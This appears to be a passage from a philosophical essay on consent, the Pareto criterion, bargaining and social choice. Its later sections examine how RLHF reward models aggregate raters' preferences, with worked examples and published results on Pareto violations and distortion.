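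These comparisons also need a common scale for Ann's and Ben's utilities. If each of Ann's points were worth two of Ben's, the average would be 9 for C and 11.5 for E, and Harsanyi's chooser would pick E. People behind the veil can't settle how the scales compare by consenting, because they need to know that before they can decide what to consent to.

Rawls and Harsanyi disagree mainly about risk. Rawls held that the parties have no basis for assigning probabilities, and that people choosing the terms of their whole lives should not gamble if they can be sure of a satisfactory minimum. Harsanyi objected that someone who always guarded against the worst outcome would turn down a far better job in another city because the plane might crash. Rawls replied that such caution suits only special choices, including the choice of principles of justice. Dworkin mentions critics who think naturally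 cautious people would choose Rawls's principles but natural gamblers would not. If they are right, a theorist who wants a definite answer has to decide how cautious the choosers are as well as how much they know.

Dworkin argues that the veil of ignorance changes what is in people's interest, so its defenders can't say that it only stops people from choosing principles that unfairly favour themselves. If Ann knew how talented she was, she might prefer a principle that gave her more scope to benefit from her talents. We can reject that principle without a veil if it is obviously unfair. Otherwise, we need some other reason to make her choose as though she didn't know about her talents.

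### From equality to inequality

Rawls also suggested an argument for the difference principle that does not rely on the veil of ignorance. Fisher and McClennen (2011), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*, reconstruct it from Rawls's text and from work by the political philosopher Brian Barry. The argument starts from an equal distribution, on the ground that nobody deserves the talents they were born with, and concludes that it would be irrational to insist on equality if some unequal distribution would make everyone better off.

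This isn't enough to pick a distribution. Rawls wrote that, starting from equality, "there are indefinitely many ways in which all may be advantaged". The argument therefore selects the most equal of the Pareto optimal distributions that benefit everyone. Equality is also the disagreement point, so anyone who dislikes a proposal can insist on equality instead.

Let S be the equal starting point, and suppose Ann is more talented than Ben and won't do her most productive work for less than 7. C is then unavailable, and the most equal point left on the line x + y = 12 gives Ann 7 and Ben 5. The argument selects this point, and so does the difference principle, since no other available point gives Ben as much.

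Fisher and McClennen say that it would be irrational to turn down (7, 5) and stay at S. That seems right if those are the only choices, but it would be just as irrational to turn down A if the only alternative were S. The reason to choose (7, 5) over A is the requirement to pick the most equal distribution, which comes from the case for equality and not from anyone's self-interest. Fisher and McClennen reject bargaining based on threats, and describe the result as cooperation in which nobody gains at anyone else's expense. That is true compared with S, but compared with A, (7, 5) gives Ann 2 less and Ben 2 more.

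The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected in 1995 that the two halves of the argument conflict. If Ann could do the same work for 6, then C is possible, and only her unwillingness prevents it. C would be better than S for both of them, and better than (7, 5) for Ben. Someone who believes in equality could therefore refuse (7, 5) in favor of C, without irrationally insisting on S. And if Ann's talents gave her no claim to a larger share at the start, it is hard to see why they should give her one later.

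Barry had already considered this sort of objection. He answered that the freedom to choose one's occupation is a basic liberty, which takes priority over the difference principle. Justice does not require Ann to do demanding work for lower pay, and it would take coercion or moral pressure to make her. This is a good reason not to force her, but it may not answer Cohen, who could agree that she should be free to choose her work and still criticise her for asking so much.

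Fisher and McClennen reply that if C is possible, some unequal option will be better for Ann and no worse for Ben, so insisting on C would be irrational too. Ann might work an extra evening and keep what she earns, which would give her 6.5 and leave Ben with 6. If such an option exists, inequality can be an improvement over C. But the gap is now half a point instead of 2, so the reply justifies a little extra pay for extra work, not the 7 that Ann was holding out for.

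### Reasonable rejection

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks what nobody could reasonably reject, rather than what everyone would accept. In the 1982 formula that Stark quotes, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any system of rules that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". People in Scanlon's version know who they are, but they want to find principles that others with the same aim could also accept.

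Scanlon's test applies to general principles, such as the principle that whoever makes an offer may choose any option that leaves everyone better off than before. This principle would allow Ann to choose A. Ben has no complaint if we compare A only with S, because he gains 1. But under the test we must also compare the principle with alternatives, such as one that requires people to share the gains equally. Under that alternative, Ann and Ben would get C, and Ben would have 6 instead of 3.

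Ann has a complaint about C too, since it gives her 6 instead of 9. If Ann's and Ben's utilities are comparable, each of them stands to lose 3. But Ben would have only 3 under A, while Ann would have 6 under C, so his complaint is plausibly stronger. If so, he could reasonably reject a principle that allows A, even though he prefers A to S.

The worst-off person doesn't always win under this test. Scanlon wrote in 1982 that the force of her objection also depends on how badly off she is in absolute terms and how much better off she would be under the alternative, and that we must weigh it against the complaints of people who would do worse under the alternative. Suppose C is unavailable and Ben asks for D. He would get 4 instead of 3, but Ann would get 4 instead of 9. The difference principle favours D because its lowest number is higher. Scanlon's test may well favour A, since Ann would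 lose five times as much as Ben would gain, unless 3 is so bad that the extra point matters a lot to him.

Actual consent raises a similar question about alternatives. Enoch (2024) argues in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* that people always consent to one thing rather than another, even if they don't mention the alternative. Suppose a patient pays a drug company for a medicine she needs. Her consent seems valid. Now suppose a thief steals her medicine and sells it back to her. In both cases she would rather pay than go without, so each sale is a Pareto improvement over leaving her without the medicine. But she never agreed to pay the thief rather than keep her medicine in the first place.

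According to Enoch, which alternative matters depends on what the person was entitled to, and from whom. If Ann and Ben own their land jointly and Ann owes Ben an equal share of what it produces, his agreeing to A rather than S doesn't mean he has given up his claim to C. If she owes him only S, it may be enough that he prefers A to S.

The better option may also be one that the other party doesn't owe. In another of Enoch's examples, a man who has been threatened hires a bodyguard. He would much rather not need one, but the bodyguard isn't responsible for the threat, so the man's agreement to pay is valid. He can't later refuse to pay on the grounds that he should never have been in danger.

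There is a similar case against refusing A when C really is impossible. If A and S are the only options, Ben's refusal makes Ann worse off by 7 and himself worse off by 1, leaving him at 2. He can say that the division is unequal, but no alternative would be better for him. Rejecting A then seems unreasonable, and anyone who rejected it on his behalf would make the worse-off person even worse off.

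The harm from refusing an offer often falls on people other than those who refused it. Suppose a charity offers to open a clinic for five days a week in a town and two days a week in a poor village nearby. The district council turns it down because the villagers deserve as many days as the townspeople. The villagers gain if the charity responds by dividing the days more equally. But if it spends the money in another district, they lose the two days they were offered, while the councillors may have doctors of their own.

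So it matters whether the charity is able to do better. If the village has no usable road for most of the week, two days may be the most anyone could provide. If the charity is following a donor's wish to have a busy clinic with his name on it, the council may have good reason to ask for more, but it still has to consider what will happen to the villagers if the donor says no.

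## What the Pareto criterion asks of an aggregation rule

If the donor says no, the district gets no clinic, although the townspeople and the villagers would all rather have one. The Pareto criterion requires an aggregation rule to avoid results like this, and most theories of collective choice include some version of it. It is one of the conditions in the theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while also satisfying the Pareto criterion, ranking any two options only by how people rank those two, and preventing any one person from dictating the result.

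The Pareto criterion allows a rule to make some people worse off. Individual rationality, the bargaining requirement that nobody end up worse off than without a deal, does not. Neither requirement implies the other. A rule that picks E satisfies the Pareto criterion but leaves Ben worse off than at the status quo, S. A rule that picks D makes both people better off than at S but violates the criterion, because both would do better still under C.

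Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations that might build an AI system together. A system that serves only the first nation is Pareto optimal, but the second nation would be better off not taking part.

The two requirements differ even more when people's interests conflict completely. Suppose a third person, Cal, ranks the six options in the opposite order to Ann. Any change that makes Ann better off makes Cal worse off, so no option is a Pareto improvement over any other, and the Pareto criterion permits all six. Individual rationality permits only S, the status quo, because it lets anyone veto a move away from S, and S is Cal's favourite.

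Even the phrase "nobody worse off" needs some care. Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto*, distinguishes an option that is at least as good for someone from one that is merely not worse. The two come apart when a person can't rank her options. Suppose Ann and Ben each find law and music so different that neither career seems better, equal or worse, and a small bonus doesn't change this. Consider four ways to assign them jobs:

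1. Ann gets law with a bonus, and Ben gets music.
2. Ann gets law, and Ben gets law with a bonus.
3. Ann gets music with a bonus, and Ben gets law.
4. Ann gets music, and Ben gets music with a bonus.

Each assignment is better than the next for one person and not worse for the other, and the fourth is better than the first in the same way. If "not worse" were enough for an improvement, every assignment could be improved on, and the rule could choose none of them. The definition in terms of utilities avoids this problem only by assuming that people can rank all their options.

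### Harsanyi's theorem

The Pareto criterion seems weak because it applies only when nobody disagrees. But in 1955 John Harsanyi proved that a version of it has strong consequences when combined with the standard theory of choice under risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present the theorem with three assumptions:

- **Individual preferences.** Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility. The theory derives this from a few axioms, such as independence: if someone prefers one lottery to another, mixing the same chance of a third into both does not change her preference.
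- **The collective ranking.** It satisfies the same axioms.
- **Ex ante Pareto.** If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective ranking treats them as equally good. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, it ranks the first higher.

It follows that the collective ranking orders options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. With two people, the sum is

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

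where both weights are positive. The utilities must now represent people's choices between lotteries as well as their rankings of options. Ann's 4 for D lies halfway between her 2 for S and her 6 for C, so she must be indifferent between D and a coin toss between S and C.

To see why the theorem holds, set each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, and suppose every combination is possible. Write (a, b) for an outcome that gives Ann a and Ben b, and set the collective value W(0, 0) at 0.

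1. Compare two coin tosses. One leads to (a, b) or (0, 0), and the other leads to (a, 0) or (0, b). In both, Ann has an even chance of a or 0, and Ben has an even chance of b or 0. Both people are indifferent between the tosses, so the collective ranking must treat them as equally good.
2. The collective value of a lottery is its expected value, so ½W(a, b) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b). Therefore W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).
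3. Ann is indifferent between a for certain and a lottery that gives her 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. If Ben gets 0 either way, ex ante Pareto implies that W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). By the same reasoning, W(0, b) = b × W(0, 1).
4. Therefore W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1).

The weights are W(1, 0) and W(0, 1), the collective values of giving one person the best outcome and the other the worst. The theorem requires only that these values be positive.

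| Option | Ann | Ben | Total | 0.6 Ann + 0.4 Ben | 0.4 Ann + 0.6 Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A | 9 | 3 | 12 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 12 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| E | 11 | 1 | 12 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

With equal weights, A, B, C and E tie at 12. With weights of 0.6 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben, the rule picks E, or A if E is unavailable. Any weight above one half for Ann makes the rule pick E, which leaves Ben below the status quo. A weighted sum with positive weights always satisfies the Pareto criterion, but it can violate individual rationality.

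A, B, C and E lie on a straight line, so C, the even split, can tie with the others, but no weights make it the only winner. Critch notes the same difficulty and suggests adjusting the utilities slightly so that the frontier curves.

Choosing the weights is the same problem as comparing utilities between people. Giving Ann one and a half times Ben's weight has the same effect as multiplying all her utilities by 1.5 and then using equal weights. The theorem shows that a collective ranking of this kind requires comparing Ann's gains with Ben's, but it doesn't show how to compare them. Developers who train an AI system on feedback pooled from many people also weight those people's preferences, whether or not they mean to.

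We can also question the proof's assumptions. In the first step, one coin toss makes Ann and Ben lucky or unlucky together, while the other always leaves one of them with nothing. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the first, but ex ante Pareto rules this out because Ann and Ben are each indifferent between the two. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics therefore accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but not for lotteries. Others deny that the collective ranking should satisfy independence. With equal weights, a coin toss between A and B is worth as much as A, but Ben might well accept the coin toss as fair and refuse A.

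### From "everyone prefers it" to "we should do it"

A collective has no preferences of its own, so in practice someone, such as an official, has to rank the options for its members. Ex ante Pareto is an assumption about her ranking. If the members are Ann and Ben, and both prefer C to D, she must too. More generally, she must prefer every change that helps somebody and harms nobody, even if she gains nothing from it herself. This doesn't follow from Ann's and Ben's preferences, since an official who cared only about her own career might be indifferent between C and D. It is a very plausible moral principle for people who choose on others' behalf.

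An official who accepts this principle and satisfies the expected utility axioms must also have some rate at which she trades Ann's utility against Ben's. If she gives Ann's utility a weight of 0.6 and Ben's 0.4, she will move them from C to E, where Ann gains 5 and Ben loses 5. She started from respect for unanimous preferences, but Ben opposes this move and never agreed to the weights. His agreement with Ann about C and D doesn't give the official authority to settle a question on which they disagree.

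People can also agree unanimously without having a unanimous preference. Mongin points out that strategic voters might elect a president unanimously even though some of them prefer another candidate. The Pareto principle doesn't apply to this election, but the voters have still chosen their president. Voting is an act, and it can authorise a result that some of the voters would not have ranked first.

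### Whose business is it?

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that the Pareto criterion can conflict with even a limited form of personal freedom. Most people think that some choices are a person's own business, whatever the majority wants. Sen's examples include the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly. The theorem requires only that at least two people each have one pair of options that their own preference decides between. No rule can guarantee this, satisfy the Pareto criterion and select at least one option for every possible set of preferences.

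The standard example involves a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Prude and Lewd. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their preferences, from best to worst:

- **Lewd:** Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, no one reads it.
- **Prude:** no one reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.

If what each man reads is his own business, we can't choose "Prude reads it", because Prude would rather no one read it, or "no one reads it", because Lewd would rather read it himself. The Pareto criterion rules out the only remaining option, "Lewd reads it", because both men would prefer Prude to read it.

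One reply is that the two men could make a deal. If each does as he likes, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. Both would prefer a contract under which Prude reads it and Lewd doesn't. If they sign one freely, each has used his freedom to give some of it up, and no one has overridden anybody's rights.

This is a good reply when they do sign, but their preferences don't guarantee that they will. Prude may refuse on principle to promise to read something he finds obscene. Lewd may decide that he shouldn't arrange what another man reads, even though the idea amuses him. The contract would also be hard to enforce, because someone would have to check that Prude was reading and not just turning the pages. If they could vary the terms, for example by having Prude read only half the book, they might not agree on which version to sign.

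If they don't sign, an official could still impose the result they both prefer. She would have to make one man read a book he doesn't want to read and take it away from the other, who does. She could truthfully tell them that they both prefer this to what would have happened if she had left them alone, but neither has given her permission to impose it.

Other replies restrict the Pareto principle itself. We could ignore preferences about other people's private lives, or use the principle only to choose a system of rights and then accept whatever people do within it. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can arise even if people understand and describe the same events differently.

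### Agreement for opposite reasons

Prude and Lewd at least agree about the facts. Mongin uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases in which people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In one example, an international organisation offers to pay for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Two groups in the poor country both want the bridge but expect different effects from it. One expects a flood of foreign goods and people, and hopes this will sweep away what it considers a backward way of life. The other treasures that way of life and expects only a little extra traffic, which would make it more comfortable.

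Suppose the first group values a transformation of the country at 10 and a little extra comfort at −2, because comfort would make the old ways easier to put up with. The second group values the transformation at −10 and the comfort at 2. Both groups value having no bridge at 0. If the first group thinks the bridge is 90 percent likely to bring the transformation and otherwise brings only comfort, its expected value to them is 8.8. If the second group thinks the transformation is only 5 percent likely, the bridge is worth 1.4 to them. But if the two groups shared an estimate, they would never both want the bridge, because the first group gains only if the probability is above one in six and the second only if it is below.

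Mongin argues that the organisation should give this unanimity no weight, because people's preferences matter to an observer only through their reasons, and here their reasons conflict. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify giving it weight either, because it assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. When people differ in both their values and their probabilities, an official who follows expected utility theory usually can't respect all their unanimous preferences without copying one person's probabilities or one person's values. If she must also respect preferences that some people hold while the rest are indifferent, she can't do it at all.

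A natural remedy is to count unanimous preferences only when people agree on both the facts and the values. Mongin shows that this avoids the impossibility result but can still mislead. Suppose that 1 in 100 balls in an urn is white and the rest are black. Ann and Ben each draw a ball in private and put it back. Both draw a white one. Each thinks the other probably drew a black ball, so each is 99 percent sure that exactly one of the two balls was white. An official who hears both opinions can work out that each must have seen a white ball, so both are wrong. Ann and Ben would have realised this too if they had talked first. An official who polls people separately may therefore find unanimous support for something that they would all reject after a conversation.

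Mongin extends the objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want the first effect and put up with the second, while sentimentalists do the opposite. Mongin thinks that their shared preference for the bridge doesn't settle the matter. That is harder to accept, at least if both groups have actually agreed to the bridge. Nobody is mistaken about its effects, and people with different aims often validly agree to the same package, as when a seller wants two dollars and a buyer wants a tomato.

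Differing beliefs don't always make consent defective. Someone may sell shares because she expects the price to fall, while the buyer expects it to rise. One of them is wrong, but we don't normally say the sale lacked their consent, because both knew they might be wrong and accepted the risk. So spurious unanimity is a good reason not to infer what should happen from what everyone prefers, but a weaker reason to cancel a deal that people have made.

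### More power to the better predictor

Critch treats differing beliefs as an opportunity to bet. Two players with different utility functions and beliefs are building a machine that will act for both of them. They must choose its policy, a plan for what to do after any possible series of observations. Each knows what the other believes, and neither wants to revise their own beliefs any further, so neither is in Ann's position at the urn.

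Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are fixed starting weights, w₁ and w₂, such that at every step the machine maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o]

Here o is what the machine has observed so far. P₁(o) is the probability the first player assigned to those observations in advance, taking account of the machine's actions, and E₁[U₁ | o] is the utility this player now expects. The other symbols mean the same for the second player.

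The machine therefore evaluates each player's prospects using that player's own beliefs and gives increasing priority to whoever predicted its observations better. If the players have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal, so the priorities never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy in advance. A robot that kept the same weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities after seeing the colour would be worse than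 this policy for at least one of them.

Priority can shift very quickly. Suppose the robot divides a cake every day, Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and neither changes their estimate of the next day's colour. After one red cake, Alice's weight is 9 times Bob's. After three in a row, it is 729 times Bob's, and he will probably get no more cake for a long time.

Critch writes that the players "must" agree to this pattern or leave Pareto improvements unused. That is true if they insist on a Pareto optimal policy, but Bob may care about more than using every possible gain. He may not like gambling with his food, or he may suspect that Alice knows more about sensors than she admits. An economist could reply that Bob's utilities should already include such concerns, but then we have to ask him about them before we can know which policy is optimal.

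Whether Bob has consented to his losses depends on how the robot came to have its policy. If he accepted the bet knowing the odds and the stakes, he is like someone who bought a lottery ticket, and he can't fairly demand half the cake after seeing red. He may regret the bet, but any change now would make Alice worse off. If a manufacturer built the policy into the robot because it was Pareto optimal given the couple's beliefs, Bob is more like Posner's driver, who never chose the negligence rule. He had an opinion about a sensor but never agreed to bet on it.

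The difference matters more when the machine acts for millions of people. Many of them will be poorly informed through no fault of their own, and under this rule they would lose influence over what happens to them as well as being wrong. Mongin would also call their preference for the policy spurious, because they favour it only while they disagree about what the machine will see. If they have actually accepted the bet, that is a reasonable answer to Mongin, but an official who has only calculated that they would want it cannot give that answer.

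### Does respecting consent make everyone worse off?

The Pareto criterion has so far looked too weak to substitute for consent. But according to a well-known argument in law and economics, anyone who accepts the criterion can't give consent any weight of its own. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argue that any method of judging policies that depends on anything besides people's utilities will sometimes favour an option that is worse for everyone.

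Suppose we rank options by adding Ann's and Ben's utilities, plus a bonus of 1 if both have consented. Their utilities already include any resentment at being ordered about, so the bonus is for consent itself. If D gives each of them 4 by agreement, it scores 9. If an official instead orders a similar change and adds a small payment, so that each gets 4.4, the order scores 8.8. We then have to prefer the agreement, even though Ann and Ben would both be better off with the order.

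The argument holds however small the bonus is, because the official can always make the payment smaller. The general proof works the same way for principles such as rewarding merit or making the punishment fit the crime. It starts with two situations where each person's utility is the same but the principle favours one, and then adds to the other a little of something everyone wants.

The argument is most troubling when everyone is in the same position. Suppose everyone in a country has the same health risks and preferences, and asking each patient before using her anonymised records slows medical research. If they would all live longer under a rule that lets researchers use the records without asking, someone who insists on asking is defending a rule that is worse for everyone.

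Coleman (2003), in *The Grounds of Welfare*, dismisses the broader case that Kaplow and Shavell built on this argument as a tautology. If fairness means whatever matters apart from welfare, pursuing one will sometimes mean giving up some of the other, and this doesn't tell us which should give way. But Coleman's objection doesn't fully answer the formal argument, which shows that everyone may end up worse off, not just that total welfare may fall. Many people who would accept less total welfare for the sake of fairness would hesitate to make everybody worse off.

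Another reply challenges the proof's technical assumption that a very small increase in everyone's share of some good never causes a sudden jump in the ranking. Taggart (2016) notes in *Fairness Versus Welfare* that critics have proposed fairness principles that don't meet this condition. For example, we could rank options by total utility and use consent only to break ties. This rule never violates the Pareto criterion, but consent has very little effect on the ranking.

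The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden and the legal scholar Howard Chang objected in 2003 that the result is narrower than it sounds. A society could rank its own options purely by people's utilities and still let other facts determine how it combines them. For example, it could give Ben a weight of 0.6 because Ann seized his well years ago. The seizure is part of the background to every option, so the weights stay the same across options and the weighted sum never favours one that is worse for everyone. In their reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) accept the point but call it irrelevant, because ordinary principles of fairness compare options within a society by more than utilities. They are right about the consent bonus, which treats D by agreement and D by order differently. But the objection shows that the weights Harsanyi left open can depend on who wronged whom without violating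 the Pareto criterion.

Taggart's own reply does the most to protect consent. The proof ranks situations, using a Pareto principle that determines only which of two is better. To reach a conclusion about policy, we also have to assume that we should always bring about the best situation we can, which many people who care about consent reject. A surgeon who finds a diseased left ear while operating on the right one might wait for the patient to wake up before touching it because he thinks he isn't allowed to cut. He can think this without believing that the world is better with the ear untreated. On this view, consent lifts a duty instead of adding value to an outcome as the bonus of 1 does, and the proof doesn't cover duties.

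The drawback of this reply is that someone who respects people's refusals may have to leave everyone worse off than they could have been, like the 100 villagers who didn't get their bridge. This happens whenever a good plan fails for lack of agreement, so a defender of the reply can't dismiss it as a quirk of an unrealistic proof.

The loss is often smaller than the argument suggests, though, because the official can ask people what they want. If Ann and Ben prefer the order with the payment, they will probably agree to it, and each will then have 4.4 by agreement. The people with identical health risks could also vote to let researchers use their records. The conflict remains when there is no time to ask, or when the burden of asking would outweigh what people stand to gain. If a river is about to flood a village at night, the official should start the evacuation without waiting for a vote.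 She can justify this by the danger of the flood, without claiming that the sleeping villagers have agreed.

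## What pooled human feedback shows about agreement

AI companies ask people what they want on a large scale by paying raters to compare a language model's answers. They then train the model to give more answers like the ones the raters chose. A company might claim that the resulting model behaves as people have agreed it should, but whether that is true depends on what the raters' choices mean and how the training handles disagreement among raters.

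### From many raters to one score

The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe roughly these steps:

1. The company takes a prompt and has the model write two answers.
2. A rater picks the answer she prefers.
3. The company collects many such choices from many raters and fits a reward model to them. This is a function, r, that gives every answer a single number.
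4. The company trains the language model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

In step 3, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater chooses answer X over answer Y depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

The chance that a rater chooses X is 50 percent when the rewards are equal, and it approaches 100 percent as X's reward rises further above the alternative's. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

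Suppose a woman asks what to do about her father, who has dementia and refuses to stop driving. Answer X tells her to take away his keys, and answer Y tells her to let his doctor decide. If 60 percent of raters choose X and 40 percent choose Y, the best fit puts X's reward above Y's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The number would be the same if every rater had a 60 percent chance of choosing X. The formula therefore treats a disagreement between two groups as noise in the judgement of one typical person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

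Step 4 can turn this small lead into a large one. In theory, training multiplies the odds of X over Y by 1.5 to the power of k, where k is larger when the penalty for changing the model is weaker. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives X 60 percent of the time when k is 1, 88 percent when k is 5 and 98 percent when k is 10, which leaves less than 2 percent for Y, the answer the other raters chose.

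Suppose raters also see answer Z, which tells the woman to let her father keep driving. The 60 percent rank the answers X, Y, Z. The 40 percent, who care more about the father's independence, rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Preferred to X by | Preferred to Y by | Preferred to Z by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

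If every pair comes up equally often and each answer can have any reward, the fitted rewards follow the order of these averages, which is also the order that the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, would give. Y now has the highest reward, although 60 percent of raters still prefer X to Y. That may be a sensible compromise, since Y is everyone's first or second choice. But Y overtook X only because the company also showed raters an answer that Y beats easily, not because anyone changed their mind about X and Y.

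### What a comparison leaves out

Like consent, a rater's choice is an act, but it doesn't give anyone permission to do anything. The rater says which of two texts is better, often by criteria the company gave her, such as helpfulness.

In the basic version of the method, she can't reject both answers. If she thinks both X and Y would be cruel to the father, she still has to pick one, and her choice counts as much as an enthusiastic one. Like the robber's victim, she can prefer one option without agreeing to either.

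The rewards don't have a meaningful zero point either. The formula uses only differences, so adding 100 to every reward would leave its predictions the same. The rewards can show that X is better than Y, but not that either is better than the status quo, in which the woman might have asked a friend. A company could include "I can't advise you on this" among the answers that raters compare, which would supply a baseline for this conversation but not for the decision to release the model. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists other kinds of feedback that developers could collect, including votes to approve or disapprove of an answer, which would at least let raters reject both X and Y.

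Neither the father nor most of the people he might run over are raters. Conitzer and colleagues distinguish a system's stakeholders (everyone it will affect) from the people who give feedback, whom developers have often recruited through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk. They suggest choosing a representative sample of stakeholders or letting stakeholders elect representatives. A representative sample would improve the company's estimate of what everyone else prefers, but such an estimate is at best evidence of hypothetical consent. The reward model also has to score answers and prompts that no rater has seen.

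Raters also don't see most of the alternatives. An answer that suggested a driving test might have pleased both groups, but raters couldn't choose it if the model never wrote it. The company is like the official who showed Ben only A and S.

Comparisons also don't measure how much people care. If half the raters choose X and half choose Y, they may all be nearly indifferent or form two camps with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison from each rater can't distinguish these cases, but two can be enough under certain conditions.

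### Rewards that go against everyone

Standard training does not guarantee that a model will respect even the preferences all its raters share, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. If the reward model can give each answer any reward, the fitted rewards do satisfy the Pareto criterion. But a real reward model also has to score new answers, so it calculates rewards from an answer's features. Ge and colleagues studied linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Even when raters' own preferences have this form and the company training the model knows each rater's full ranking, Bradley–Terry fitting and a wide range of similar methods sometimes give an answer a higher reward than one that every rater prefers.

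To see how this happens, suppose the features in their example are detail and warmth. Sixty percent of raters value the two equally, while 40 percent dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Three answers have detail and warmth scores of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The larger group ranks them in that order, and the smaller group ranks them in reverse. Every pair therefore splits 60/40, and the best fit spaces the rewards evenly. Only the detail scores are also evenly spaced, so detail gets a weight of about 0.27 and warmth gets 0.

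Adding a near-copy of each answer hardly changes the weights. The copy of the third answer has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth. The larger group prefers the copy because its gain in warmth is larger than its loss in detail, and the smaller group prefers it because it has less detail. But the reward depends almost entirely on detail, so the copy gets a lower reward than the original.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that the problem can still occur with more flexible reward models, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network. The paper restores the Pareto criterion for linear rewards, but only with idealised data, in which the differences between answers are all the same size and point equally in all directions.

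These proofs show only that violations can happen. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measured how often they occur in data from a deliberation experiment, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements. Standard fitting of a linear reward reversed 2.24 percent of the preferences that all five people shared, and 22.71 percent of those that only a majority shared. The paper's own method, which penalises such reversals directly, reduced these figures to 0.44 and 1.72 percent. The paper tested both methods on the same rankings used to fit them, so reversals may be more common with new statements.

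With many more raters, unanimity becomes rare. A company could then satisfy the Pareto criterion on almost every pair of answers simply because the criterion doesn't apply to them.

Hollender and Kraiczy therefore think the criterion is more useful when the "voters" are a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, an idea that Conitzer and colleagues also discuss. Unanimity then means that one answer is better by every principle, which is a good reason to prefer it. But principles can't consent, and somebody has to choose which ones to use.

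### Doing well on average

Because raters seldom all agree, researchers also study how well training serves people on average. Gölz and colleagues measure this by "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a model could achieve to the average utility the trained model does achieve. A distortion of 2 means that average utility could be as low as half of what was possible.

They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that she picks the better of two answers more reliably when the difference is larger. A number, β, measures how reliable she is. When β is 5, she picks the better answer about 73 percent of the time if the difference is 0.2, and about 99 percent of the time if it is 1.

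Distortion arises because different populations can produce the same data. With β at 5, a 60/40 split in favor of X could come from users who all prefer X by 0.08, or from a population in which 70 percent prefer X by 0.35 and 30 percent prefer Y by 1. X has the higher average utility in the first population, but Y does in the second.

Gölz and colleagues proved that, with one comparison from each user, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

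(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It does without rewards, and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad, and it can grow exponentially with β when training must keep the model close to its original behaviour.

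Even a distortion of 1 would not show agreement, because the average can be as high as possible while many people lose. When X and Y are the only choices and the model doesn't need to stay close to the original, Nash learning always gives X, because X wins 60 percent of comparisons. Nash learning has the best guarantee for the average, but here it never gives the other 40 percent the answer they chose.

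Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to groups. Their method lets a model answer users differently depending on which groups they belong to. The groups may overlap, but the developers must name them in advance. With enough comparisons, the bound on distortion holds within every group simultaneously. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with this method, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

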